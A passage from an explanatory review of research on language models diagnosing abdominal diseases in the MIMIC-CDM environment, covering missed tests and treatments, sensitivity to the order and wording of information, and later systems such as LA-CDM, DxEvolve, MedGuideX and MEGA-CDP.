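| Diverticulitis: colectomy | 22.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Diverticulitis: drainage of an abscess | 16.7 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Pancreatitis: fluids, pain relief and monitoring | 39.8 | 71.3 | 42.9 |
| Pancreatitis: drainage of infected dead tissue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

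For appendicitis, the models often omitted antibiotics and basic support, even though both are routine. All three recommended surgery for nearly every eligible patient, but none recommended antibiotics for more than about a quarter. For diverticulitis, they usually recommended antibiotics but rarely a later colonoscopy, which examines the inside of the colon for cancer.

The wording of the instructions may account for some of the missing treatments. Hager and colleagues told the models to keep the treatment section "direct and to the point". In the synthetic example, WizardLM's entire treatment plan was surgery to remove the appendix. That answer follows the instruction and names the right operation, but it gets no credit for antibiotics or support under the scoring rules. The models weren't asked for a complete list of treatments, so the low scores don't show that they couldn't have named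 the missing ones. A plan that omits those treatments would still be unsafe if staff carried it out exactly as written.

OASST never recommended a colectomy, which removes the diseased part of the colon, for patients with severe diverticulitis, and Llama 2 Chat recommended it for only 22.2% of them. The brevity of the models' answers does not explain these omissions well. A colectomy may be the most important treatment for a patient whose colon has perforated, so even a short answer should mention it first. The groups were probably small, though. Two patients out of nine would give Llama 2 Chat's 22.2%, so the differences between the models mean little.

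The zeros for pancreatitis are harder to interpret because of timing. Hager and colleagues compared the models' plans with all the operations recorded during the hospital stay, but a model gives its plan at diagnosis. Dead tissue in an inflamed pancreas usually becomes infected only after days or weeks of illness, so an infection that later needed drainage might not yet have developed. A missing colectomy is better evidence of poor treatment advice, because a perforated colon can already be visible on the first CT scan. But if the model never requested the scan, the error was partly in its choice of tests.

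### Does a skipped test mean a hasty diagnosis?

Hager and colleagues conclude from the missing tests that the models are hasty and tend to diagnose before considering all the facts of a case. One objection is that the blood tests the checklist requires depend on the patient's true disease, which the model isn't given when it chooses tests.

In the synthetic example, WizardLM ordered a complete blood count, liver tests, a renal panel and a urinalysis for a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen. The patient had appendicitis, for which the checklist requires only a test for inflammation, so these orders earn full credit. If a patient with the same history had turned out to have pancreatitis, the same orders would have failed the enzyme category, even though they would have been just as reasonable given the information available.

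The objection is much weaker in practice because a patient with unexplained abdominal pain needs most of these tests anyway. Doctors order them to find out which organ is affected. The treating doctors didn't have the discharge diagnosis when their patients arrived either, and their records include every category that the checklist requires. In the environment, the model can cover the whole list with three requests, and additional blood tests only take up space in the conversation.

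This reply is more convincing for some tests and patients than for others. Pancreatitis usually causes pain in the upper abdomen, which gives a doctor an obvious reason to measure lipase. It is therefore hard to excuse that OASST requested neither enzyme for more than four in ten pancreatitis patients, even though some of them may have had less typical symptoms. The case for counting the severity tests against a model's diagnosis is weaker, since those tests are mainly used to plan treatment.

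The objection also doesn't apply to the physical examination, which all four guidelines recommend. Abdominal pain was reason enough for WizardLM to perform one, whatever the disease. Much the same is true of imaging, because appendicitis, cholecystitis and diverticulitis all usually require a scan, and a model that hasn't ruled them out has good reason to request one. Although Hager and colleagues chose not to penalise missing scans, these may be better evidence of premature diagnosis than the missing blood tests.

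A diagnosis is premature if the model gives it before requesting the tests needed to support it, and a log of the model's requests is enough to establish that. Some of these diagnoses may have been hasty, meaning that the model settled on an answer too early, but the context limit may have forced others. In other cases, the model may have lost track of which tests it had already requested, or failed to recognise that a disease was still possible. The percentages of missing tests don't distinguish between these causes.

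They also don't show how often a missing test would have changed the diagnosis. A researcher could find out by restarting the conversation at the point where the model gave its answer, supplying only the missing result, and asking again. If the diagnosis changed from wrong to right, stopping early had mattered for that patient. Hager and colleagues don't report this experiment. Their full-information condition comes closest, but it supplies the examination, blood tests and scans all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of a single missing test.

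## How the order, amount and wording of information changed the diagnosis

Hager and colleagues studied whether the order in which a model receives findings, rather than the order in which it requests tests, changes its diagnosis. They did this in the full-information condition, so a missing test can't explain a changed diagnosis. They also varied how much of the file the models received and how the instructions worded the request for a diagnosis.

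### Six arrangements of the same file

The standard file listed the history first, then the physical examination, the laboratory results and the imaging reports. Hager and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on each disease across all six orders of the last three.

Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 percentage points between its best and worst orders of information, a net difference of about 97 correct diagnoses among 538 patients. More diagnoses than that could have changed, because the net figure subtracts patients diagnosed correctly only in the worst order from those diagnosed correctly only in the best. The largest gap was 7.9 points for OASST and 5.4 points for WizardLM, both on cholecystitis.

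Because the models always chose the most probable next token, the same file would produce the same answer every time, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain these gaps. But each figure is the model's largest gap across four diseases, between the best and worst of six orders, and a typical change of order had a smaller effect.

For each model, the best order also differed from disease to disease.

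### Choosing an order requires a suspected diagnosis

For the invented patient with known gallstones, upper abdominal pain and a very high lipase, a doctor who wanted a second opinion from Llama 2 Chat would do best to present the information in the order that suits pancreatitis. But the doctor would know to do that only if they already suspected pancreatitis. A doctor who suspected cholecystitis would choose the order that suits that diagnosis, which might make the model more likely to agree with the wrong answer. Hager and colleagues argue that having to choose the order this way removes the benefit of an unbiased second opinion.

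The accuracy measure makes this concern more serious because it doesn't penalise a model for diagnosing a disease too often. If one order makes the model diagnose pancreatitis more often in all patients, its pancreatitis score rises even though it is no better at telling the four diseases apart. Some differences between orders may have arisen this way. Checking this would require counting the false diagnoses of each disease under each order.

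A hospital could instead use one order for every patient and accept lower accuracy on some diseases. It could also run all six orders and send any case with conflicting answers to a doctor. Running all six wouldn't require a suspected diagnosis, but it would take six times as much computing and wouldn't show which answer was right.

### One kind of result compared with the whole file

To test the effect of the amount of information, Hager and colleagues gave the models the history and only one of the other three blocks. For almost every disease, the models did better this way than with the whole file. The table shows the largest improvements they report, added to each model's accuracy with full information.

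| Disease and model | Whole file | History and one block | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholecystitis, Llama 2 Chat | 48.1% | 66.6% (imaging) | +18.5 |
| Cholecystitis, WizardLM | 37.4% | 53.9% (imaging) | +16.5 |
| Pancreatitis, Llama 2 Chat | 48.0% | 69.6% (laboratory) | +21.6 |
| Pancreatitis, OASST | 64.5% | 74.0% (laboratory) | +9.5 |
| Pancreatitis, WizardLM | 73.8% | 82.4% (laboratory) | +8.6 |

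The most useful block of information was the one a doctor would expect. The whole file contained the same decisive scans and lipase results, but the models used them less well when they came with the rest of the file.

Some of the additional information could point to the wrong disease. Gallstones are a common cause of pancreatitis, so a pancreatitis patient's scan may show them. A model given only the laboratory results can't mistake those stones for the main problem, but it also has no access to scan findings that show an inflamed gallbladder in other patients. Laboratory results alone would therefore be a poor basis for diagnosing everyone.

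With the whole file, the three models' average accuracy ranged from 58.8% to 67.8%. If a clinician could pick the best single block for each disease, the averages would rise to 72.2% for Llama 2 Chat, 70.9% for OASST and 71.8% for WizardLM, and the gap between the models would nearly disappear. This suggests that they differed less in medical knowledge than in how well they handled a long file. The higher averages are theoretical, however, because the clinician would need to know the disease before choosing the block.

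### "Final", "main" or "primary" diagnosis

The standard instructions asked for the patient's "final diagnosis". When Hager and colleagues asked for the "main diagnosis" instead, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis rose by 7.0 points, while WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis fell by 10.6 points. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 5.2 points.

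"Final", "main" and "primary" diagnosis mean much the same thing to a doctor, but the researchers changed more than that one word. The standard instructions asked for a final diagnosis "of the most severe pathology", and the versions with "main" and "primary" left that phrase out. The phrase could steer a model towards answering "cholecystitis", the more severe problem, rather than "gallstones", which the scoring rules counted as wrong. Leaving it out may therefore explain part of WizardLM's loss.

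Larger changes to the instructions also had mixed effects. Removing both the general instructions and the request for a diagnosis raised Llama 2 Chat's score by 5.1 points on cholecystitis and lowered it by 16.0 on pancreatitis. Removing only the medical terms from the general instructions had effects ranging from a gain of 6.2 points for WizardLM on diverticulitis to a loss of 3.5 for OASST on pancreatitis.

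A hospital could standardise the wording more easily than it could choose the right order of information for each patient. It would still have to test that wording on every disease, since a change that improves the diagnosis of one can worsen that of another, and repeat the tests whenever it replaced the model.

### Summarising and removing normal results

Hager and colleagues tried two remedies that didn't require retraining. One was the summarising step in the sequential condition, which raised average accuracy by about one percentage point. They instructed the model to copy abnormal findings word for word, combine normal ones and put the most important information first. This saved space but also changed the amount and order of the information, and the small benefit could have come from any of these changes.

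An average over all 2,400 patients includes many short cases that never needed summarising, so the effect on long cases was probably larger. Summarising can also lose abnormal results, because the model must recognise them to keep them, and these models often mislabelled values.

The other remedy was to remove every normal laboratory result from the file in the full-information condition. A program can do this by comparing each value with its reference range, so the filter doesn't depend on the model's ability to interpret numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

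| Model | Average over four diseases | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | +6.0 | +16.8 | +2.0 |
| OASST | −0.9 | +3.5 | −6.1 |
| WizardLM | +3.9 | +14.8 | −4.1 |

The filter helped most with cholecystitis. On pancreatitis, it made two of the three models less accurate, even though a high lipase would have stayed in the file. One possible reason is that the filter removed normal liver and gallbladder values, which make a gallbladder problem less likely and so support a diagnosis of pancreatitis.

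Removing normal results also makes a normal test look like one that nobody ordered. A normal lipase, for example, is good evidence against pancreatitis, and the model loses that evidence when the result is removed. A filter could avoid this by replacing the normal values with a list of the tests that came back normal. Hager and colleagues didn't use their filter in the rest of the study, and they write that a model should ideally do best with all the available information.

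### Possible causes

One possible cause of these results is a position effect, in which a model gives more weight to text in certain places, such as the end of the file. Hager and colleagues cite earlier research that found order effects in multiple-choice questions and in searches through long texts.

A position effect could explain why the best order differs by disease. If a model gives more weight to whatever comes last, it will do best on cholecystitis when the imaging comes last and best on pancreatitis when the laboratory results do. A researcher could test this by checking whether each model's best order always puts the most useful information for the disease in the same place. The article doesn't discuss this test.

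Another possible cause is distraction, where extra findings draw the model towards the wrong disease. The gains from single blocks and from the filter both fit this explanation. But both changes also shortened the file, so the experiments can't separate distraction from a general difficulty with long texts. A better comparison would replace the missing block with neutral text of the same length.

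The context limit is a less likely cause of the order effect. All six versions of a file contain the same blocks, so they are about equally long, and files averaged only about half the limit. The limit may have contributed to the quantity effect in the longest cases. Repeating the analysis with only the patients whose files fit within the limit would show how much it contributed.

Compression could also have made the models less stable. The researchers used copies that stored most of the models' numbers in 4 bits each, a quarter of the usual 16. They report no runs with uncompressed models, so their results can't show whether compression had this effect.

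Finally, the models may have been sensitive to any change in the text, so even an edit with no medical meaning could change the diagnosis in a borderline case. Changing the instructions shifted accuracy by up to 16 points, close to the largest effect of order. To isolate the effect of order, a study would also need to measure how many diagnoses change after a medically meaningless edit.

### Reordering experiments with newer models

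MedEVM, a benchmark that Feng, Lu and colleagues built from 1,050 published case reports, includes a comparison of this kind (*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, 2026). They tested nine models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Each model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives one finding per turn. After each finding, it either waits for the next or gives a final diagnosis. It can't request tests, but unlike the models in the 2024 order experiment, it can stop before it has seen every finding.

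Feng and colleagues had three other language models mark the point in each case at which the findings rule out every diagnosis but the correct one, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They then shuffled the findings before that point in up to four ways and left the rest unchanged, so a model that waits until the marked point has received the same facts in every version.

Shuffling the information changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 ones, which measure changes in accuracy. The shuffling figures also include cases in which the model gave a diagnosis under one order but never answered under the other. A model that answered early under both orders may have seen different facts each time.

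The fairer comparison with the 2024 experiment uses only the pairs in which the model reached the marked point under both orders. In those pairs, eight of the nine models gave different diagnoses under the two orders in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases. The ninth and smallest model, Qwen3-8B, nearly always answered too early and reached the point under both orders in only seven cases. At the marked point, the probabilities that a model assigned to the ten diagnoses were almost the same under both orders. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from whether and when the model answered, rather than from how it interpreted the evidence.

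Feng and colleagues tested the effect of a medically meaningless edit by reassigning the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses, leaving the findings and the order of the list unchanged. This changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. Shuffling the findings had a larger effect across all cases, so order mattered beyond this general instability. But among models that had waited for the same facts, shuffling changed 6.2% to 20.6% of outcomes, no more than reassigning the letters did. General instability could account for most of that remaining effect, although the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cases.

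Order sensitivity also fell when the researchers used a system that supplied notes on how to distinguish similar diseases and made a separate call to the model to review the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. Across five models, the share of diagnoses that changed after reordering fell from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%. The system both added medical knowledge and reduced early answers, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two made the diagnoses more stable.

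Laboratory results can have a particularly strong effect on when a model answers. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split exam-style cases into pieces and moved only the laboratory results, which arrived on turn 2, 5 or 10 in ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini first answered on the turn with the laboratory results in 75.0% of cases when that was turn 2, 13.9% when it was turn 5 and 8.3% when it was turn 10. Its instructions were to wait until it had enough information.

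The percentages correspond exactly to 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, so the sample was probably small. The low figure for late results is partly due to timing, because a model that has already answered on turn 4 can't give its first answer on turn 10. The jump at turn 2 is harder to dismiss, because eight turns of evidence remained.

Fang and colleagues also tested the effect of preventing a model from answering early. On cases from the MedQA licensing questions, 76.5% of GPT-5-mini's first answers were correct when it saw the question at the start. When the researchers held the question back until the last turn, it scored 95.0%, almost the same as the 95.5% it scored with the whole case in one message. Receiving the facts in pieces did little harm as long as the model couldn't answer before the end. However, these are exam cases, from which the writer has already removed most of the irrelevant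 findings. Hospital files contain far more irrelevant findings, and the Llama 2 models had trouble with them.

The remaining experiment tested the choice of facts separately from their order. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had GPT-5.5 request information about cases it could diagnose from the complete file. The model then reviewed each complete case, without being given the correct diagnosis, and ranked the facts it rated most useful. After three requests, the model had gathered about two new facts on average and diagnosed 33.1% of the cases correctly. With the same number of facts chosen in hindsight, it diagnosed 63.0% correctly.

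For 100 of these cases, Ling changed the order and the facts separately. Reranking the same facts raised the score from 34.3% to 43.7%, and replacing them with facts chosen in hindsight raised it to 70.3%. The score is AUSC, not final accuracy, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that more patients were diagnosed correctly. On this measure, the choice of facts mattered almost three times as much as their order. For a model that has to request its own tests, a poor choice of tests is therefore likely to do more harm than an unhelpful order of results.

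All three studies used published cases or exam questions, which are tidier than hospital records. When Bao and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in records of real admissions, their agent's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which was within the margin of error.

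## Later attempts on the same cases: trained agents and encoded guidelines

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of improving diagnosis on the MIMIC-CDM patients. One team trained a model to choose tests, another gave its agent notes on earlier patients, and a third turned clinical guidelines into training questions. All three report higher accuracy, but some examined the tests their models requested more closely than others.

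### Newer models with the complete file

Full-information scores have risen considerably without any special method. In the 2024 study, OASST averaged 67.8%. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the complete files of 1,000 MIMIC-CDM patients, 250 with each disease. DeepSeek-V4 diagnosed 90.1% of them correctly, GPT-5.0 85.1%, Claude Haiku 4.5 81.6% and Kimi-2.6 74.6%. Qwen3.5-9B also reached 81.6%, with roughly an eighth as many parameters as the Llama 2 models in the 2024 study.

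The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Hager and colleagues searched the answers for accepted phrases, whereas Shen and colleagues used a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which accepted synonyms and close paraphrases. More lenient marking could explain a few points of the rise, but probably not all of it.

Training on these particular diseases improves accuracy even more than using a larger model. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on some of the patients and tested it on others. Given every available result, the model averaged 92.8% accuracy. Sorting this hospital's patients into four groups from their complete files is a much narrower skill than emergency diagnosis, and it requires no choice of tests.

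### A reward for the diagnosis and a charge for each test

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' main system, LA-CDM, works in the sequential condition and uses the same small Qwen model in two roles. In the first, the model takes the findings so far and outputs the most likely of the four diseases, with a confidence from 0 to 10. In the second, it takes the findings, that hypothesis and its confidence, and either requests another test or gives the final diagnosis. It can request the physical examination, any type of imaging and the most common laboratory panels.

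Nobody knows the best sequence of tests for each patient, so the researchers had no correct sequences for the model to imitate. They used reinforcement learning instead. The model makes several attempts at the same patient, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely in future. Each attempt earns

*reward = score for the diagnosis − total cost of the tests performed*

The model receives a fixed positive score for a correct diagnosis, a fixed negative score for a wrong one, and a separate penalty for a reply in an invalid format. Because a CT scan costs far more than a blood test, the model benefits from requesting a CT scan only when it is likely to change the diagnosis.

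A model that has to decide when to stop also needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. The researchers trained the model's stated confidence with a separate reward. With confidence *c* rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is log *c* when the model's hypothesis is right and log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. For a hypothesis that is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p* log *c* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*), which is highest when *c* equals *p*, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward. Training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

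The table shows sequential results for Bani-Harouni and colleagues' test patients, with accuracy in per cent. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model writes a short thought before each action. Hager and colleagues used a similar method.

| System | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis | Average of four diseases | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, untrained | 66.7 | 62.9 | 74.9 | $1,480 |
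| LA-CDM, untrained | 72.0 | 57.5 | 64.5 | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM, trained with no charge for tests | 82.1 | 72.3 | 82.3 | $1,428 |
| LA-CDM, trained with a charge for tests | 75.0 | 73.5 | 81.3 | $1,296 |

Training raised LA-CDM's average by 16.8 points, but part of that gain only closed a gap with ReAct, because the untrained two-role design was 10 points less accurate. The trained system was 6.4 points more accurate than ReAct and spent about 12% less on tests.

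The charge for tests saved $132 per patient but lowered average accuracy by one point. Most of that loss was in diverticulitis, where accuracy fell by 7 points. Diverticulitis is the rarest of the four diseases in the dataset, so the fall may represent only a few patients.

LA-CDM also scored about 26 points higher than OASST in the 2024 sequential condition. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because their prompts list the four possible diseases and the available tests. OASST was given neither list, so it had to identify pancreatitis as a possibility before it could look for it.

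### Cheaper work-ups and better ones

Lower costs are weak evidence of better test ordering. The reward doesn't depend on following guidelines, so an attempt that skips the physical examination and guesses correctly receives a reward at least as high as one that includes it. A premature diagnosis, in the sense used here, can therefore receive the highest reward whenever the history makes one disease likely. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report accuracy and cost, but not how often the model requested the examination or, for pancreatitis, lipase.

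LA-CDM most often requested ultrasound for suspected cholecystitis (64.9% of cases) and CT for appendicitis (85.1%). The LA-CDM paper describes these choices as consistent with guidelines. Ultrasound is the scan preferred by the cholecystitis guidelines, although LA-CDM did not request it in about a third of cases. For appendicitis, the paper cites Di Saverio and colleagues, but routine CT conflicts with that guideline's preference for ultrasound first at intermediate risk.

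The records also limit what the model can learn, because it can explore only work-ups within recorded care. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn to skip unnecessary tests but can't discover a new strategy. They don't discuss the further risk that a model trained on many patients could learn to treat the availability of a test as a clue. For example, an ultrasound on file suggests that a clinician suspected the gallbladder.

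LA-CDM was more accurate while spending less, and its choice of scans was plausible. It is unknown whether LA-CDM also omitted fewer blood tests and examinations.

### Notes from earlier patients

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, left the underlying model unchanged and gave it a searchable collection of notes on earlier patients. Their agent, DxEvolve, builds and uses the collection as follows:

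1. The agent works through an earlier patient's case in the sequential condition and gives a diagnosis.
2. A program checks its requests against rules for the patient's actual disease and writes feedback, for example that the agent requested no suitable abdominal scan.
3. The model receives the whole exchange, the correct diagnosis, the feedback and a list of the tests that the patient's clinicians ordered. It then writes one short note.
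4. The note describes how the patient presented, advises which tests to order in similar cases, and explains how to weigh the findings.
5. With a new patient, the agent writes a brief description of the case, and a search program returns the notes with the most similar presentations. The agent's instructions tell it to ignore advice that doesn't fit the patient's own findings.

One published note is based on the case of a woman with right-sided abdominal pain, vomiting and several earlier operations. The agent had diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue, but she had cholecystitis. The note recommends a physical examination, blood tests and an abdominal ultrasound, with CT only if the ultrasound is inconclusive. It also warns against assuming an obstruction because of earlier surgery. If the agent retrieves this note for a similar patient, the note gives it a specific reason to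 request an ultrasound and check the gallbladder.

The notes are ordinary text, so a clinician can read, correct or delete them. This is an advantage over LA-CDM, whose training is stored in the model's weights. Two clinicians rated a sample of 40 notes for correctness, usefulness and generality. Notes from the last few hundred patients averaged 4.47 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for notes from the first 300.

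### How much the notes improved diagnosis

Ren and colleagues tested DxEvolve on 400 patients and built the notes from the remaining 2,000. They used four open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and compared each with the same model running in Hager and colleagues' original framework. DxEvolve improved accuracy by 11.2% on average. It was 9.1% more accurate with the notes than without them, so the notes account for most of the improvement. Nearly all of the notes' benefit came from the first 1,000 patients, and the next 1,000 added only 0.9%.

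On the 80 patients from the 2024 physician comparison, the best version of DxEvolve averaged 90.4% and the doctors averaged 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. DxEvolve's score is more impressive because it had to request its information, while the doctors had the complete file. But DxEvolve had also studied notes on patients from the same hospital with the same four diseases, and the doctors didn't know that only four diseases counted. Ren and colleagues present the doctors' score as a reference point rather than a matched comparison.

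DxEvolve also did better on these 80 patients than the same models did with the complete file, although having to request information usually lowers accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step process keeps models from overlooking important findings in a long record. Access to the notes could also explain the result, because a model that answers in a single step has no chance to search them.

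Some of the benefit may come from the diagnoses in the notes. The note-writing instructions allow a note to include the correct diagnosis and common misdiagnoses, and every note comes from a patient with one of the four diseases. Retrieved notes can therefore suggest the likely diagnosis as well as a useful test.

A test on 293 patients at the Chinese PLA General Hospital helps to separate these effects. For appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis, the Boston notes improved accuracy by 5% in English translations of the records and 6.3% in the original Chinese. For liver abscess and urinary tract infection, which none of the notes covered, accuracy improved by 4.5%. The notes therefore contain some advice that is useful elsewhere, though only 50 patients had either of these two diseases, and only 11 of them had a urinary tract infection. The gain was about half as large as in Boston,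 which suggests that part of the notes' value there was specific to the hospital or the dataset.

### How the notes affected test requests

DxEvolve is one of the few systems with published scores for both recorded care and guideline adherence. To measure agreement with recorded care, Ren and colleagues averaged four figures:

- whether the agent requested a physical examination;
- the overlap between its laboratory tests and those on file;
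- the overlap between its scans and those on file, matched by type and body region;
- whether it requested the main kinds of test in the usual clinical order.

The overlap measures penalise both missing tests and extra ones. DxEvolve averaged 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for the same models in the original framework.

The guideline score is the average of three components, each out of 100. The agent receives 100 for examining the patient first, 50 for examining later and 0 for never examining. The laboratory component measures coverage of the recommended test categories, with less weight on secondary tests. For imaging, only the first scan counts, and it earns 100 if preferred, 50 if acceptable and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent that examines first, orders every recommended blood test and chooses an acceptable scan scores 83. DxEvolve scored higher than the original framework with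 all four models.

The instructions explain much of this improvement. Under them, DxEvolve must perform at least one physical examination, one laboratory test and one scan before diagnosing, starting with the examination. An agent that follows these instructions gets full marks for the examination under both scoring systems. Hager and colleagues' framework left these choices to the model. The higher scores suggest that a few explicit rules can prevent the most basic omissions, but they are poor evidence that the agent learned to order tests from experience.

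Ren and colleagues compared DxEvolve's test ordering only with that of the original framework, not with that of the version without notes, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the notes on ordering. Without the notes, DxEvolve kept its structured work-up but was only about 2% more accurate than the original framework. Requiring a fuller work-up therefore seems to have contributed less to accuracy than the notes did, perhaps because the notes helped the agent interpret the results it already had.

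The agreement with recorded care should also be interpreted with some caution. The model writes its notes from lists of tests that clinicians at the same hospital ordered, so the score partly measures how well the agent has copied local habits. Those habits may be good, but the agent would score just as high for copying wasteful ones.

Ren and colleagues' published example of a complete work-up reaches the correct diagnosis but contains errors. An elderly man with right-sided pain has a white cell count of 7.6, within the reference range of 4.0 to 11.0, yet the agent says he has leukocytosis, a raised count. The agent also mentions swelling of the gallbladder wall before it requests the MRCP that first shows it, so either the agent invented the finding or the printed example isn't an exact log. The MRCP report ends with an impression that names acute cholecystitis, although Hager and colleagues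 had removed such sections to avoid revealing the diagnosis. Because the example may have been edited, it doesn't establish that the reports in the experiment included these impressions. If they did, requesting a scan would sometimes have given the agent the diagnosis.

### Guidelines as executable rules

Shen and colleagues trained MedGuideX on rules from clinical guidelines instead of patient records. They began with 37,970 documents, kept 841 from American sources, and used language models to extract recommendations. They converted each usable recommendation into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no conditions that ends in a recommended action. They then turned the trees into short computer programs and kept the 2,793 that ran correctly.

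In an invented example, a program recommends referral only if a patient is at least 65 and has a kidney filtration rate below 30. A factual training question gives the model both values and asks for the recommendation. The program can calculate the answer for any patient, so the researchers can generate and mark thousands of questions without a doctor.

A counterfactual question hides one value. It might state that a 70-year-old met the criteria for referral but omit the filtration rate. The model then has to predict the recommendation for the same patient at age 60. To do this, it must infer that the rate was below 30, change the age, and apply the rule again, which changes the answer to no referral.

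The researchers trained Qwen3.5 on 4,963 factual and 5,028 counterfactual questions with written explanations. They then applied reinforcement learning, using only the factual questions and rewarding answers that matched the program's output. The table compares MedGuideX with other ways of using guidelines, all based on Qwen3.5-9B and tested in the full-information condition.

| Method | Correct diagnoses on 1,000 MIMIC-CDM-FI patients |
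|---|---|
| No guidelines | 81.6% |
| Training on the raw text of guidelines | 78.4% |
| Retrieving guideline passages for each case | 82.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a model judge that compares reasoning with guidelines | 83.4% |
| MedGuideX | 85.2% |

MedGuideX corrected 42 of the base model's errors and introduced 6 new ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain is modest, and DeepSeek-V4 scored higher without this training. The comparison with training on raw guideline text is more informative. That training made the model slightly worse at diagnosis, while practice in applying the guidelines' conditions made it better.

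These results don't measure test ordering, because MedGuideX had the complete file from the start. Its training may not transfer well to ordering either. The factual questions supply every value the rule needs, and the counterfactual ones teach the model to infer a missing value from the outcome. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's lipase has no outcome to infer it from and should order the test. The decision trees could be used to train a model to order tests, since each one lists the values a decision requires, but Shen and colleagues didn't use them that way.

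Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, listed the findings that guidelines associate with appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis, marked those findings in patient records, and trained selected parts of a model to give them more weight. Average diagnostic accuracy rose by 15.65%. The method addresses the distraction seen in the Llama 2 models when files were long. Like MedGuideX, it does not change how a model chooses tests, because it affects only how the model uses findings it already has.

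### Knowing a guideline and following it

OASST failed to request lipase for a patient with pancreatitis. It may not have learned that guidelines base the diagnosis on pancreatic enzymes, or it may have learned this and failed to apply it. Hager and colleagues ran their models without guideline text, so the tests the models missed don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a hospital can fix a lack of knowledge by supplying the guideline.

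So far, supplying guideline text has helped little with diagnosis. Retrieved passages improved Qwen3.5-9B by 0.9 points in Shen and colleagues' test. DxEvolve must search a collection of guidelines before each diagnosis, but it lost only 0.9% of its accuracy when Ren and colleagues removed both that search and the search of medical articles. Both figures measure only diagnosis, and guidelines could still improve the choice of tests.

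*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models follow a guideline they have been given. Its benchmark, MEGA-CDP, is built from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines published between 2020 and 2025. GPT-5.2 converted each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, and each route from the start of the tree to a conclusion became one pathway. GPT-5.2 then invented a patient to fit each of the 42,353 pathways. Because the patients are invented, MEGA-CDP is not a record-grounded environment.

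Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the guideline and a full description of the patient, then writes out the steps that lead to its decision. In the interactive setting, it receives the guideline but must ask for information about the patient one question at a time. The two settings resemble the full-information and sequential conditions, except that the model always has the guideline.

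For the main score, a model judge compares each of the model's steps with each step in the reference pathway. A program then finds the best alignment of the two sequences without changing their order, and averages the mismatch over the aligned pairs. The score ranges from 0% for complete agreement to 100% for none. Suppose the reference steps are pain, lipase and gallstones, in that order, and the model's steps are only pain and gallstones. The lipase step has to align with one of the model's two steps, neither of which it matches, so one of the three pairs is a complete mismatch and the score is 33%.

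The table shows three of the models. A lower mismatch is better.

| Model | Mismatch, single-turn | Correct decisions, single-turn | Mismatch, interactive | Correct decisions, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |

Even with the guideline and all the patient's details available, the models often departed from the recommended steps. GPT-5.4 followed the pathways most closely but made fewer correct decisions than Qwen3-235B, so a model can decide correctly without following the recommended steps, or follow them and still decide wrongly. When the models had to ask for information, correct decisions fell by an average of 40.5 percentage points, from about 65% to 25%. Some models often broke the dialogue format, but this can't explain the whole fall, because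 Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of its dialogues and still lost 30 points.

These failures were far more common when the model had to choose its own questions, and lack of access to the guideline can't explain them. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct decision after omitting some steps, adding others and taking some in the wrong order.

The size of the mismatch is harder to interpret because the score counts any departure from the order in GPT-5.2's tree, even though some guidelines don't require their conditions to be checked in a particular order. A harmless reordering can therefore look like a failure to follow the guideline. In 200 comparisons of which model's pathway was closer to the reference, two human annotators agreed with the score 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. This supports using the score to rank models, but not treating every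 mismatch as a clinical error.

MEGA-CDP also doesn't measure the models' prior knowledge, because they had the guideline in both settings. Separating knowledge from adherence would require running the same cases with and without the guideline. On the MIMIC-CDM patients, for example, researchers could compare how often a model requests lipase in each version. If the pancreatitis guideline led the model to request the test, the model had probably lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it. If the model still left the test out, more guideline text would be unlikely to help.

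## MIRA: an agent that orders tests and treatment in a simulated health record

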